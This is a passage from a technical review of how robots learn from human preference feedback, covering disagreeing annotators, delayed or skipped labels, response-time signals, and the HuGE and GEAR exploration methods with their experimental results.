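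They also tested the method with 26 people, in pairs, who ranked clips of a real Fetch robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. The usual fruit shelf was full, so the robot might knock other fruit off it. The other two shelves were for cooked meals and toys. The instructions stressed that there was no correct choice. To predict new rankings equally well, the method needed about 10% fewer rankings with well-chosen questions than with random ones. The robot never acted on the learned rewards, and the method needs the number of groups as an input. Ranking six clips also takes much more effort than comparing two.

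Recording who gave each label makes the problem easier. Chhan and colleagues used their reliability weights to sort a simulated crowd of 150 into its two groups, then combined the labels within each group and got error rates of about 1% or less. Even pairs of labels from the same unnamed person show how much people differ, and Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct part of the error that pooling causes.

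### Several reward experts in one model

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, divide the reward model itself into parts. PrefMoE is a mixture of experts, a network with several specialised components and a router that decides how much each one counts. Here the "experts" are pieces of software. The model scores a clip in four steps:

1. Two shared encoders process the robot's states and its actions separately.
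2. The router turns their combined output into four weights that add up to 1.
3. Each of the four experts examines how the states and actions fit together, and gives its own reward for every step.
4. The final reward is the weighted sum of the four.

The model trains on the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty for using the experts unequally. Without the penalty, the model came to rely on a single expert within 1,000 passes through the data.

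The labels came from real crowds, which is unusual in this field. Yuan and colleagues trained policies on fixed recordings, with five runs per task, and compared PrefMoE with three alternatives. One was the same transformer with a single expert. The other two were a basic model and a version of RIME adapted to fixed recordings, both of which score each step without using earlier steps. The table shows average benchmark scores for walking and mazes, and success rates for the robot arm.

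| Tasks | Annotators | Basic model | Adapted RIME | Single expert | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six walking datasets | 100 | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Two mazes | 100 | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Five robot-arm tasks | 10 | 62.7% | 62.5% | 73.4% | 74.6% |

PrefMoE had the best average in each group, though a single expert did better at opening a door, 81% to 75%. On the walking tasks, adding a second expert raised the score by 4.2 points, and adding two more raised it by another 2.7.

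The best evidence that PrefMoE helps with a varied crowd comes from a test on the walking tasks, in which Yuan and colleagues drew the same number of comparisons from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators. PrefMoE's score hardly changed, while the single-expert model did about as well with 10 annotators but fell well behind with 100. However, a larger crowd can bring more careless people as well as more varied aims, and PrefMoE was also less affected by plain errors. When Yuan and colleagues flipped an extra 30% of the labels at random, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score, compared with 74% for the single-expert model.

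PrefMoE can't satisfy people who want opposite things from the same clip. The router takes only the clip as input, not the annotator's identity, so every clip still gets one reward. The Borda result applies to that reward too, and in the cup example PrefMoE would also choose the medium motion. The experts can, however, apply different criteria to different kinds of clip. On one Hopper dataset, one expert seemed to specialise in a steady gait and another in moving forward. Four experts also make a larger model, which may account for some of the gain. The scores measure success on the benchmark's own reward, so they don't show whether annotators with different aims would have liked the result.

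### Asking what the comparison is about

Two people who disagree about which handover is better may still agree that one is faster and the other is safer. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collect these narrower judgements. Annotators watch two full recordings side by side. For each quality, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene, they choose the better recording or declare a tie. They can name the qualities in their own words. On a task where a robot put toast on a plate, annotators made 1,477 judgements about 295 pairs of recordings, using 41 different names for the qualities.

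A vision-language model learns to score a recording on any named quality, using a separate Bradley-Terry comparison for each judgement. It receives the name as ordinary text, so it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean nearly the same thing. The model then scores every recording, and the policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions given those scores. The operator can then ask for high scores on the qualities that matter, and change the request without retraining the robot.

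Torne and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a real Franka robot arm, running each method 20 times per task. One alternative learned from a single overall preference, using about as many labels. Another imitated the original demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts.

| Task | Imitating successes | One overall preference | Named qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
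| Plating toast | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in the chosen bowl | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 34% | 75% |

Annotators found it especially hard to give an overall preference on the toast task. One attempt might use the spatula but drop the toast, while another might succeed by picking it up with the gripper, which is unhygienic. Judging specific qualities also took about half as long per label, because annotators could make several judgements after watching each pair once.

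In a simulated task, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. When asked to place the nut quickly on the right peg, the trained policy did so faster than in any recording. It could also switch to the left peg on request. In the cup example, this would let one robot hand over the cup either quickly or gently.

The method is an improvement, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Annotators no longer have to decide how much speed matters relative to gentleness, but whoever requests the scores must decide instead. Some qualities, such as how well the toast is plated, also remain matters of taste. Torne and colleagues measured whether the robot completed its tasks, not whether it could satisfy people with conflicting aims. Annotators named their own qualities for the toast task, but the researchers chose the qualities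 in advance for the other three real tasks.

### Rewards with a spread

A reward model can also record how much opinions of a clip vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model gives each clip a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread brings the predicted vote closer to 50:50 without bringing the means together. A second version replaces the normal curve with probabilities for a fixed set of possible values, so it can represent a clip that people either love or hate.

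A cautious robot can then choose behaviour by a low percentile of the distribution. Suppose a fast pass close to a person has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while a slower pass has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The 1st percentile is about −5 for the fast pass and 0.3 for the slower one, so the robot would choose the slower pass despite its lower mean.

So far the evidence comes from chatbots. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some annotators had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. Trained on both kinds of label, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Using the 1st percentile of the second version cut this to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. The mixture was also detectable from the mean-and-variance version's estimates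 of how much variation the text itself explained, which were 89% for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined.

A wide spread is a reason to look at a clip more closely, but it doesn't explain the disagreement. People may have different aims, or the camera may have hidden the gripper. The formula also treats the values of A and B as independent, so it can't represent that the people who love one clip hate the other. Using a low percentile gives the most weight to whoever likes a behaviour least, including people who misjudged it.

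### One behaviour, many behaviours, or limits

These methods can narrow the options, but they don't determine whose wishes the robot should follow. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without becoming worse for another. In the cup example, this rules out gentle, because everyone prefers medium to gentle. Fast and medium remain, and choosing between them means deciding how much each group counts.

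A single shared behaviour makes sense when many people encounter the same robot. Someone walking down a hospital corridor can't set the speed of every machine that passes, and a robot that always moves the same way is easier to predict. Shirali and colleagues also favour one policy when the system can't tell which kind of user it is serving, or when safety matters more than individual taste. They recommend maximising the average of people's rewards, and prove that under mild assumptions only a weighted sum of rewards always gives a definite answer from preference data. Computing that average requires knowing who gave which labels, and they conclude that learning it efficiently requires training separate reward models, which takes more resources. An average can also leave a small group badly off, and a shared compromise isn't always safe. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022)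 gives the example of a person who may accept either an aggressive or a timid driving style, but not one in between because it can cause an accident.

A robot that serves one person at a time can adapt to that person, so no user's preferences are overridden by a majority. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that averaging over people gives inaccurate rewards and serves some groups poorly. Their method infers a user's preferences from that user's own answers. If a crowd has already taught the robot a fast style and a gentle one, a new user may need to answer very few questions. If each answer matches the user's preferred style 80% of the time, a majority of five answers identifies that style 94% of the time. However, the robot's behaviour also affects people other than the user, and someone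 who likes a fast robot may live with someone who is afraid of it.

Some limits on a robot's behaviour shouldn't depend on preferences. People judging the itch-scratching robot from video, for example, couldn't have seen how hard it pressed. Whoever is responsible for a robot can limit its force, its speed near people and where it can go, and enforce those limits outside the learned reward, so that neither the crowd's preferences nor a user's request for a faster robot can remove them. But the people who set the limits can misjudge them, and a very strict limit can make the robot useless to someone who needs it.

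The three approaches can work together. A care home could limit force everywhere, use one moderate speed in the corridors and let residents choose how the robot hands them things in their own rooms. For that last choice, the residents' answers should count for more than the crowd's, because only the residents have to take the cup from the robot.

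## What happens when answers come late, in bursts or not at all?

A person who rates a robot live presses a button perhaps half a second after the action they mean, so it is unclear which action the rating refers to. This problem doesn't arise when people judge recorded clips over the web, because the system stores each answer with its clips. But the answer may not arrive until the next morning, and the robot may have changed its behaviour by then.

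### Which action did the person mean?

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a trainer rates a program's behaviour live by pressing one key for good and another for bad. TAMER learns to predict the rating for each possible action and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. In Tetris, the program acted less than once per second, so trainers could rate each action separately. They couldn't do that in Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, because a new action came about every 150 milliseconds.

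TAMER therefore spreads the credit for a key press over recent actions. It assumes a probability distribution f for the trainer's delay. If an action began t₁ seconds before the key press and ended t₀ seconds before it, its share of the credit is

c = ∫ f(t) dt, from t₀ to t₁

TAMER gives each recent action a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer meant that action. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely and ruled out anything faster, since people can't react in less than 0.2 seconds. If an action ends just as the trainer presses the key, it gets no credit. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. When the trainer presses nothing, TAMER learns nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

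A poor choice of f credits the wrong actions. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues had nine people each spend 15 minutes training a neural network to play the Atari game Bowling. The trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw, before giving feedback. An earlier distribution, with a mean delay of about half a second, gives about 1% or less of the credit to actions more than two seconds old. A uniform distribution reaching back four seconds gives over half of the credit to actions two to four seconds old, and it produced better players. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the best choice as unclear and largely unexplored.

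*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested COACH, which shifts each rating back in time by a fixed amount, on a small wheeled TurtleBot. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and COACH applied each rating to the action six steps earlier, a shift of 0.198 seconds. It also applied the rating to earlier actions through an eligibility trace, a running record in which older actions count for less. An action's weight halved about every 0.45 seconds for ordinary ratings and about every four minutes for the strongest rating, which was meant for long sequences. The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, with one of the researchers as the trainer.

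Reaction time is still a problem when a person supervises a robot and takes over the controls. If someone grabs the wheel just before the robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the road. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found that a policy learned less from late takeovers than from prompt ones. Their method uses a Bradley-Terry model to learn how bad each action is, and allows for how much error the supervisor tolerated before stepping in. Suppose a supervisor who tolerates 10 units of error took over after segment A, and one who tolerates 4 let segment B pass. A must then have been worse than B. If the tolerances were swapped, the takeover wouldn't show which segment was worse. The supervisors report their tolerance afterwards, since people usually know in hindsight that they were late. The method reduced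 crashes in simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid.

### When a label is hours old

Suppose a robot makes 60 attempts at a task per hour, each called an episode, and annotators take four hours to answer. Each label then arrives 240 episodes after the attempt it describes. How much this matters depends on how much the policy has changed since that attempt. A label that arrives the same afternoon still describes the current policy if the robot updates its policy only overnight. But if the robot updates after every episode, the label may describe a mistake, such as knocking over cups, that the robot no longer makes.

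The old label is still correct. In the Bradley-Terry model, a segment's reward depends on its states and actions, not on the policy, so a cup on its side is as bad as it was four hours ago. The label may also stop the robot from going back to knocking cups over, because the reward model will give that behaviour a low score.

Even a correct label may not help the robot choose between the behaviours it is currently trying. Hu, Li and colleagues showed this in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using a simple task in which a point had to move across a square to a goal. They trained the policy with PEBBLE, which picks the clips to ask about from all the stored experience. Whether it picked clips at random or by disagreement between reward models, most came from places that the current policy no longer visited. A program answered every question, and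 its answers improved the reward model overall, but they contributed little to the policy's next step.

Ratings of single actions also go out of date because people judge a robot against what they expect of it. MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to cross a grid. All of them rated the same step of the same mediocre route, on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 among people who had just watched the dog do badly, −18.3 among those who had watched it take the mediocre route twice, and −10.8 among those who had watched it do well. A positive rating from early in training may therefore mean only that the robot was improving.

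A later version of COACH, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), stores and reuses old ratings, correcting for changes in the policy's action probabilities but not for the trainer's rising standards. Comparing two clips avoids much of this problem because the annotator applies the same standard to both, but that standard can still change between comparisons. Torne and colleagues noticed that their annotators' feedback on a real robot arm became more detailed and perfectionist as the policy improved.

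### Training while answers are pending

The usual protection against delay is the 2017 arrangement of separate processes and a permanent store of labels. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform of this kind for crowds, with a shared database that many annotators can add to at the same time. But its large crowd datasets contain labels on fixed recordings, so they don't show how well online training works when answers arrive late.

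A late answer can still change what the robot learns from the 240 episodes it completed in the meantime. This requires rescoring old experience, a method that *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) introduced. Algorithms that reuse old experience store a reward with every step. Suppose the reward model gave 0.8 for dragging a cup along the table, and new labels lower that to 0.1. Without rescoring, the store contains both values for the same behaviour, and the network that estimates long-term reward trains on both. Rescoring all the stored steps replaces the old 0.8 with 0.1. In simulation on Quadruped, with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs, rescoring improved performance significantly. The 2017 system avoided conflicting rewards by training the policy only on fresh experience, which takes far more practice.

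Rescoring updates the rewards, but the questions can still be about old behaviour. Hu and colleagues addressed this with QPA, which takes its questions only from the ten most recent trajectories (complete recordings of an episode). It also draws half of the policy's training data from those ten and half from the whole store, so that the policy trains more on behaviour for which the reward model has just improved. On six locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks, QPA generally learned more than PEBBLE and SURF from the same number of comparisons. Taking even 20% of the questions from the whole store made the results worse on the locomotion tasks where Hu and colleagues tried it.

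These tests of PEBBLE and QPA did not include late answers. PEBBLE's published procedure stops at regular intervals, collects a batch of answers and continues, and the programs that stood in for annotators replied at once. With real people, a label's age is the clip's age when the question is sent plus the wait for an answer. If the robot has completed 1,000 episodes, a randomly chosen clip is about 500 episodes old, and a four-hour wait that adds 240 episodes brings its label's age to about 740. A clip from the ten newest episodes is about 5 episodes old, so its label's age is about 245 after the same wait. Asking about recent behaviour removes two-thirds of the delay in this example. Removing the rest would require quicker answers or a policy that changes more slowly.

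Late answers also make the questions less useful. A system that sends out 20 comparisons an hour and waits four hours for each answer always has about 80 pending, so it has to choose each new question without knowing those answers. If it picks pairs on which its reward models disagree, it may keep asking about the same uncertainty.

Training can continue even if answers stop altogether. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a robot can use unlabelled episodes to refine its behaviour and explore. But the reward model stops improving while the policy keeps moving into behaviour that no one has judged, where the model's errors are likely to be larger. On some Quadruped tasks in Hu and colleagues' tests, QPA at first learned faster than an algorithm given the true reward, then stagnated once the questions ended. During a long gap, it may be safer to slow or pause the policy's updates. A gap should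 do less harm in methods such as HuGE and GEAR, which use people's answers only to choose where the robot explores.

### Fleets of real robots

Recent systems for real robots also separate acting from learning. In *SOP* (2026), a fleet sends its experience and any human takeovers to a learner in the cloud, which trains continuously and sends updated policies back. The training methods SOP can run include RECAP, which combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections. Developers applied RECAP to laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly. On the hardest task, it more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Another asynchronous system, RAPolicy, improved a single policy across five real tasks while needing fewer human interventions, according to *Stable and Efficient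 Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026).

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training with up to 96 robots at once. Operators mark each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. An attempt enters training only once it has a label, but the other robots keep working, and they may be running different versions of the policy. The system handles the two kinds of label differently:

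- Success. The recording goes into a shared store, and the policy learns to imitate its actions. The store keeps only a rolling window of recent successes.
- Failure. The system takes up to three seconds of the recording and searches the store for successful attempts that passed through similar situations. The policy then trains on those more often. The three seconds end a third of a second before the recording does, partly because the failure signal may have come late.

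On a phone-packaging task with 96 robots, the success rate rose from 79.2% (95 of 120 trials) to 98.3% (118 of 120). The trials used two robots that had supplied no training data. Across the fleet, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, but faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time because the rest of the fleet kept working.

A late success label should do little harm in this design, since the recorded actions worked whichever version of the policy chose them. Late failure labels lose more of their value, because they are meant to direct training towards the policy's current weaknesses. The experiment varied the number of robots, not how long labels took. The people who supplied the labels also reset the robots, so they were very different from a remote crowd that answers when it likes.

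### Who answers, and which questions go unanswered

Robots in a fleet work at different speeds, and the 96-robot system evens out the data that reaches its training computers. Labels from a crowd need similar balancing. If one annotator takes 3 seconds per comparison and another takes 12, they supply 1,200 and 300 labels in an hour each, so 80% of the data comes from the faster one. If they want different things from the robot, the reward model mostly learns the faster annotator's preferences. Dividing the weight of each label by the number of labels from that annotator gives both people equal total weight. This reduces precision, so the 1,500 labels are about as informative as 960 equally weighted ones.

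The time of day has a similar effect. If all the annotators work the same eight hours and the robot trains around the clock, two-thirds of its training happens while nobody is answering. A system that asks only about the newest clips will collect no labels on what the robot did overnight. Hiring in a second region fills the gap, but if one region judges the morning's clips and the other judges the evening's, the learner can't easily separate differences between the two groups from changes in the robot. Sending some of the same clips to both regions would show whether the groups judge differently.

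Skipped questions also distort the data, because people don't skip at random. Suppose that 30% of annotators notice that clip A is slightly better, 10% think B is, and 60% see no difference and skip. If the system discards the skips, 75% of the remaining labels favour A, and the Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of 1.10, which exaggerates a difference that most annotators couldn't see. If the system counts each skip as a tie, with half a vote for each clip, A gets 60% and the gap is 0.41.

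Counting every skip as a tie would be wrong too, because annotators may skip for different reasons. If the gripper hid the object, they may not be able to tell which clip is better. If both clips were hopeless, a tie would record that they were equally good but not that both were bad. An annotator who has to leave after 200 comparisons hasn't judged the next one. The system can only treat these cases differently if it asks for the reason, or at least records whether the clips finished playing.

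### What a quick answer can reveal

The time that someone takes to choose may show how strongly they prefer one clip. Psychologists describe such choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for A or for B. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed proportional to the reward gap d, so people decide large differences quickly and near-ties slowly. If a researcher looks only at the choices, the model is identical to Bradley-Terry, which is why *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) can add response times to an ordinary reward model. With the threshold set to match the usual formula, the average decision time, as a share of the time for a tie, is

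tanh(d/2) / (d/2)

| Reward gap in favour of A | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time, relative to a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% |

Almost everyone picks A whether the preference gap is 5 or 10, so choices alone barely distinguish the two, but decision time is half as long at the larger gap. Response times could also help with anonymous crowds whose members want different things, the subject of *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026). A 50:50 vote can come from two groups with strong opposing views or from people who see no difference between the options. People with strong views should answer quickly, and people who see no difference should be slow.

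Response time also depends on a person's caution, which makes answers slower but more consistent, and on the fixed time needed to take in the question. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) separates both from the strength of the preference. For robot clips, the fixed time includes watching them, so a longer clip could make a preference look weaker than it is.

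Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, deal with such differences by comparing times only within a group, such as one annotator's answers or one session:

1. Sort the group's comparisons from the fastest answer to the slowest.
2. Add an artificial last item with a fixed strength of zero.
3. Train the reward model so that its predicted gaps reproduce this order. Each gap is the reward of the chosen clip minus that of the rejected one, so ranking it above zero also means predicting the annotator's choice.

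A group with a single comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so labels without a usable response time can go into the same training set. In tests on artificial data, the method matched a plain Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Shuffling the response times removed the gain, which shows that the gain came from them. But a program had generated those times, and in the robot-control tests the strength signal came from simulated returns instead of human response times.

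A remote crowd would be a harder test. Annotators who click without watching answer very quickly, so a learner that infers stronger preferences from faster answers would infer the strongest preferences from those clicks. Ranking response times within one person's answers doesn't help if that person starts carefully and rushes through the last fifty. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that many existing datasets contain time stamps from which researchers could recover response times. For crowd labels, the useful time stamp is the moment when the clips appeared on the annotator's screen. If response time were measured from when the system sent the question, a two-second decision after a four-hour wait would look like a very weak preference.

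## Can feedback guide a robot without becoming its objective?

In most of the methods so far, people's answers become the robot's reward, so wrong answers can change what the robot is trained to do. A reward both defines success and guides the robot towards it by giving credit for progress along the way. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) separate these roles with a method called HuGE (Human Guided Exploration). The designer specifies the goal, people's comparisons influence only where the robot explores, and the robot learns how to act from its own recordings. They argue that wrong or missing answers can slow the robot's learning but can't change what it eventually learns.

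### Learning from attempts that miss

Suppose a robot tries to push a block to the middle of a table but leaves it in the left corner. The attempt failed, but it shows how to push a block to the left corner. Hindsight relabelling, an idea from 1993, replaces the intended goal with one the robot reached, so that a failure becomes a useful example.

HuGE uses a version that Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*. The policy receives a goal as well as the current state, and training repeats four steps:

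1. Give the policy a goal and record the attempt.
2. Pair every moment in the recording with every later moment.
3. For each pair, treat the action at the earlier moment as the right way to get to the state at the later one.
4. Train the policy to imitate these actions, then start again with the new policy.

A recording with 50 states gives 1,225 pairs, and nobody has to score any of them.

But relabelling only teaches the robot to reach places it has already been. Torne and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated floor of nine rooms, where an agent starts in the middle room and has to get round the walls to the room above. With relabelling alone, the agent learned to reach some of the lower rooms, but when given a goal in the upper room, it walked into the wall. Another method, which kept returning to the least visited places, found the upper room only after searching the rest of the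 floor, although someone looking at a map could have told the agent which way to go.

### A trail of breadcrumbs

HuGE's annotators see two states that the robot has visited, along with the goal, and say which state is closer to it. Their answers train the goal selector, a network that estimates each state's distance d from the goal. HuGE's published formulas conflict over whether a small number means near or far. In the follow-up system, GEAR, a small distance means close, and the probability that an annotator calls A closer than B is

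P = exp(−d(A)) / (exp(−d(A)) + exp(−d(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with −d in place of the reward. The selector then helps to collect new experience:

1. Choose. The system picks a state that the robot has already visited, called a breadcrumb.
2. Return. The policy tries to go there, and stops when it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time.
3. Explore. The robot takes random actions from that point for a fixed number of steps.
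4. Learn. The recording joins the store, and the policy trains on all of it by relabelling.

The system chooses a breadcrumb with probability proportional to exp(−αd), where α sets how heavily the choice relies on the selector.

| State | Estimated distance | Chance of being chosen, α = 1 | Chance of being chosen, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 67% | 40% |
| B | 2 | 24% | 33% |
| C | 3 | 9% | 27% |

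Suppose wrong labels have swapped the estimates for A and C. With α = 1, the robot sets out for A, the best place to explore from, in about one attempt in 11, instead of two in three with correct estimates. With α = 0.2, it sets out for A in about one attempt in four, instead of two in five. A low α therefore limits the damage from errors but wastes time when the selector is accurate.

The right α also depends on how many states are in the store. If 100 states have an estimated distance of 3 and one has a distance of 1, the system with α = 1 picks the closest state 7% of the time. Raising α to 3 increases that to 80%.

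### Simulated tasks and simulated errors

Torne and colleagues first tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, with a program answering the comparisons. The table shows the average distance from the goal at the end of training, over four runs, in each task's own units. Two columns show results for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In one, PPO was trained to maximise a reward learned from comparisons, and in the other, the hand-written reward that the program used to answer comparisons.

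| Task | HuGE | Relabelling alone | PPO, learned reward | PPO, hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 11.72 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.87 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

HuGE beat the learned reward on every task, but not always because it kept people's answers out of the objective. On the last four tasks, PPO did about as badly with the hand-written reward as with the learned one, so errors in the learned reward can't explain most of the gap. HuGE and PPO explore and train their policies differently, and either difference could account for HuGE's advantage. The first two tasks are better evidence for keeping answers out of the objective, because PPO succeeded on them with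 the hand-written reward and failed with the learned one.

To test the effect of errors, Torne and colleagues added random noise to the distances that the program compared in the four-room task. The start is about 1.6 units from the goal, and they used noise levels of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. If these are standard deviations and each distance gets its own error, a noise level of 0.3 reverses about 12% of answers about states 0.5 units apart, roughly the distance between neighbouring rooms, and 41% of answers about states 0.1 units apart. At a noise level of 1, the shares are 36% and 47%. The robot needed more practice as the noise increased, but it learned to reach the goal at every level.

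At the highest noise level, the selector rated three places as close to the goal, though only one was. A policy trained to maximise that rating could settle in either of the wrong places. HuGE sent the robot to all three, and relabelling taught it to reach each one, including the real goal.

In another test, the selector stopped learning when the robot entered a particular room. The robot still reached the goal, but it took longer the earlier the selector stopped learning. Torne and colleagues attribute this success to random exploration, relabelling and the small chance that the system would pick the goal itself. The selector can also give sensible estimates for places nobody has asked about. When the program answered only if one state was clearly closer than the other, learning was again slower but still possible.

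### Labels or robot time

Asking for labels more often reduces the amount of practice a robot needs but increases the total number of labels. Torne and colleagues found this in the four-room task, where they asked for labels every 1, 15, 100 or 500 episodes, and GEAR showed the same trade-off. The number of questions in each batch mattered less. Batches of 5, 20 and 100 questions led to success after a similar amount of practice, although asking one question at a time was much slower.

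A learned selector also reduces the number of labels needed. Torne and colleagues compared it with a version of an earlier method, dynamical distance learning, in which a person picks the most promising state directly. The selector needed 40% fewer labels when questions came every 15 or 100 episodes, and 59% fewer when they came every 500. With direct picking, two of four runs failed when questions came every 100 episodes, and three of four failed when they came every 500.

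More practice is easy to get in simulation, so it can make sense to ask people for fewer labels there. On a real robot, practice is usually the bottleneck. For one of HuGE's real tasks, a person gave about 130 labels during at least 20 hours of training. At four seconds per label, the typical pace of HuGE's volunteers, that is about nine minutes of work. Ten times as many labels would take less than an hour and a half, which is worthwhile if it saves the robot a few hours.

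### HuGE's crowd and its robots

Torne and colleagues also had 109 people in 13 countries judge pictures of a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. They suggested 30 questions per person, which took less than two minutes on average, and collected 2,678 labels. The robot learned faster from these labels than from the program's, perhaps because people noticed progress that the hand-written reward missed. It also learned faster from them than from the 1,670 labels that four people gave in a second run.

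The result shows that a robot in simulation can learn from brief contributions by many non-experts. It doesn't show that a large crowd is better than a small group, because the crowd also gave 60% more labels. The volunteers were acquaintances of the project's collaborators, so they were probably more careful than paid strangers. They also saw a video of a successful attempt and a few example answers. All the kitchen runs started with five demonstrations.

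If an annotator didn't answer within 30 seconds, the system skipped that batch of questions and went back to training. The experiment therefore tested missing answers more than late ones. Late answers should do little harm here, but the robot has to explore without them until they arrive.

HuGE also trained a real LoCoBot, a small mobile robot with an arm, on two tasks. The robot learned to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere using about 130 labels. The paper gives the training time for this task as 20 hours in one place and about 30 in another. The robot also learned to draw the letter U, using 150 labels over six hours. Each run began with five demonstrations and had a single annotator, who gave all the labels. The MIT EECS article *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* attributes the labels for these real-world tests to the 109 volunteers, but the paper describes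 that crowd only in connection with the simulated kitchen.

The drawing task also made random exploration risky. Every stray mark stayed on the board until the end of the attempt, so one wrong move spoiled the drawing. Torne and colleagues therefore had to keep the exploration short and extend it slowly.

### GEAR: robots that nobody resets

HuGE starts each attempt from the same situation. In simulation that takes no effort, but on the LoCoBot the researchers had to build a mechanism to put the objects back and write a script to erase the drawing board. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, removed the need for regular resets. Their system, GEAR (Guided Exploration for Autonomous Reinforcement learning), has the robot alternate between reaching the target and returning to the start, and the same policy learns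 both.

Without resets, a state that is close to the goal may be a bad place to send the robot. Suppose the robot once went through a narrow door and is now stuck behind a sofa on the other side of the room. The door may be the best breadcrumb according to the goal selector, but the policy has never travelled there from behind the sofa. GEAR therefore adds a reachability filter:

1. Draw a batch of previously visited states as candidates.
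2. Estimate how often the training data pairs the robot's current state with each candidate as a relabelled goal.
3. Discard the candidates for which this estimate falls below a threshold.
4. Choose among the rest with probability proportional to exp(−d). If none are left, act at random.

The filter works because the policy learns by imitating recorded journeys. If many of them go from the robot's current state to a candidate, the policy can probably repeat one. In the earlier example with three states, a filter that rules out A leaves B with a 73% chance and C with 27%. If the threshold is too low, the filter lets through states that the robot can't reach, and if it's too high, only the most familiar states remain. Of the four values that Balsells and colleagues tried on a four-room task, the second lowest worked best. *MENTOR* (2024) deals with a similar problem by using human feedback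 to choose subgoals and limiting how far away they can be.

GEAR learned more efficiently than HuGE on four simulated tasks without resets, with a program answering in place of people. In the pushing task, the robot reached a larger share of the places GEAR chose than of those HuGE chose, even though GEAR picked a new one every five steps and HuGE picked only one per episode.

Balsells and colleagues then trained two real robots with labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk. A TurtleBot learned to drive between opposite corners of a furnished room, using 453 labels that 40 workers gave over eight hours. A Franka arm learned to push an object between two corners of a small arena, using 200 labels that 22 workers gave in one hour. On average, each worker gave about ten labels.

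Experiments seldom combine a paid crowd with a real robot, so these runs are important evidence. They don't show how much the crowd contributed, though, because Balsells and colleagues report no run of the same robots without the crowd's labels. Each robot began with about ten demonstrations, and in the pushing task a person nudged the object out of a corner about once every half hour. The policy also learned from the positions of coloured markers, tracked by an overhead camera, rather than from raw video.

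To find out whether expertise matters, Balsells and colleagues trained GEAR on the simulated four-room task with labels from four sources.

| Who answered | People | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers who passed a screening test | 66 | 445 |
| People recruited by a university mailing list, mostly experts in computer science or robotics | 29 | 752 |
| One non-expert | 1 | 327 |
| One expert who knew the project well | 1 | 341 |

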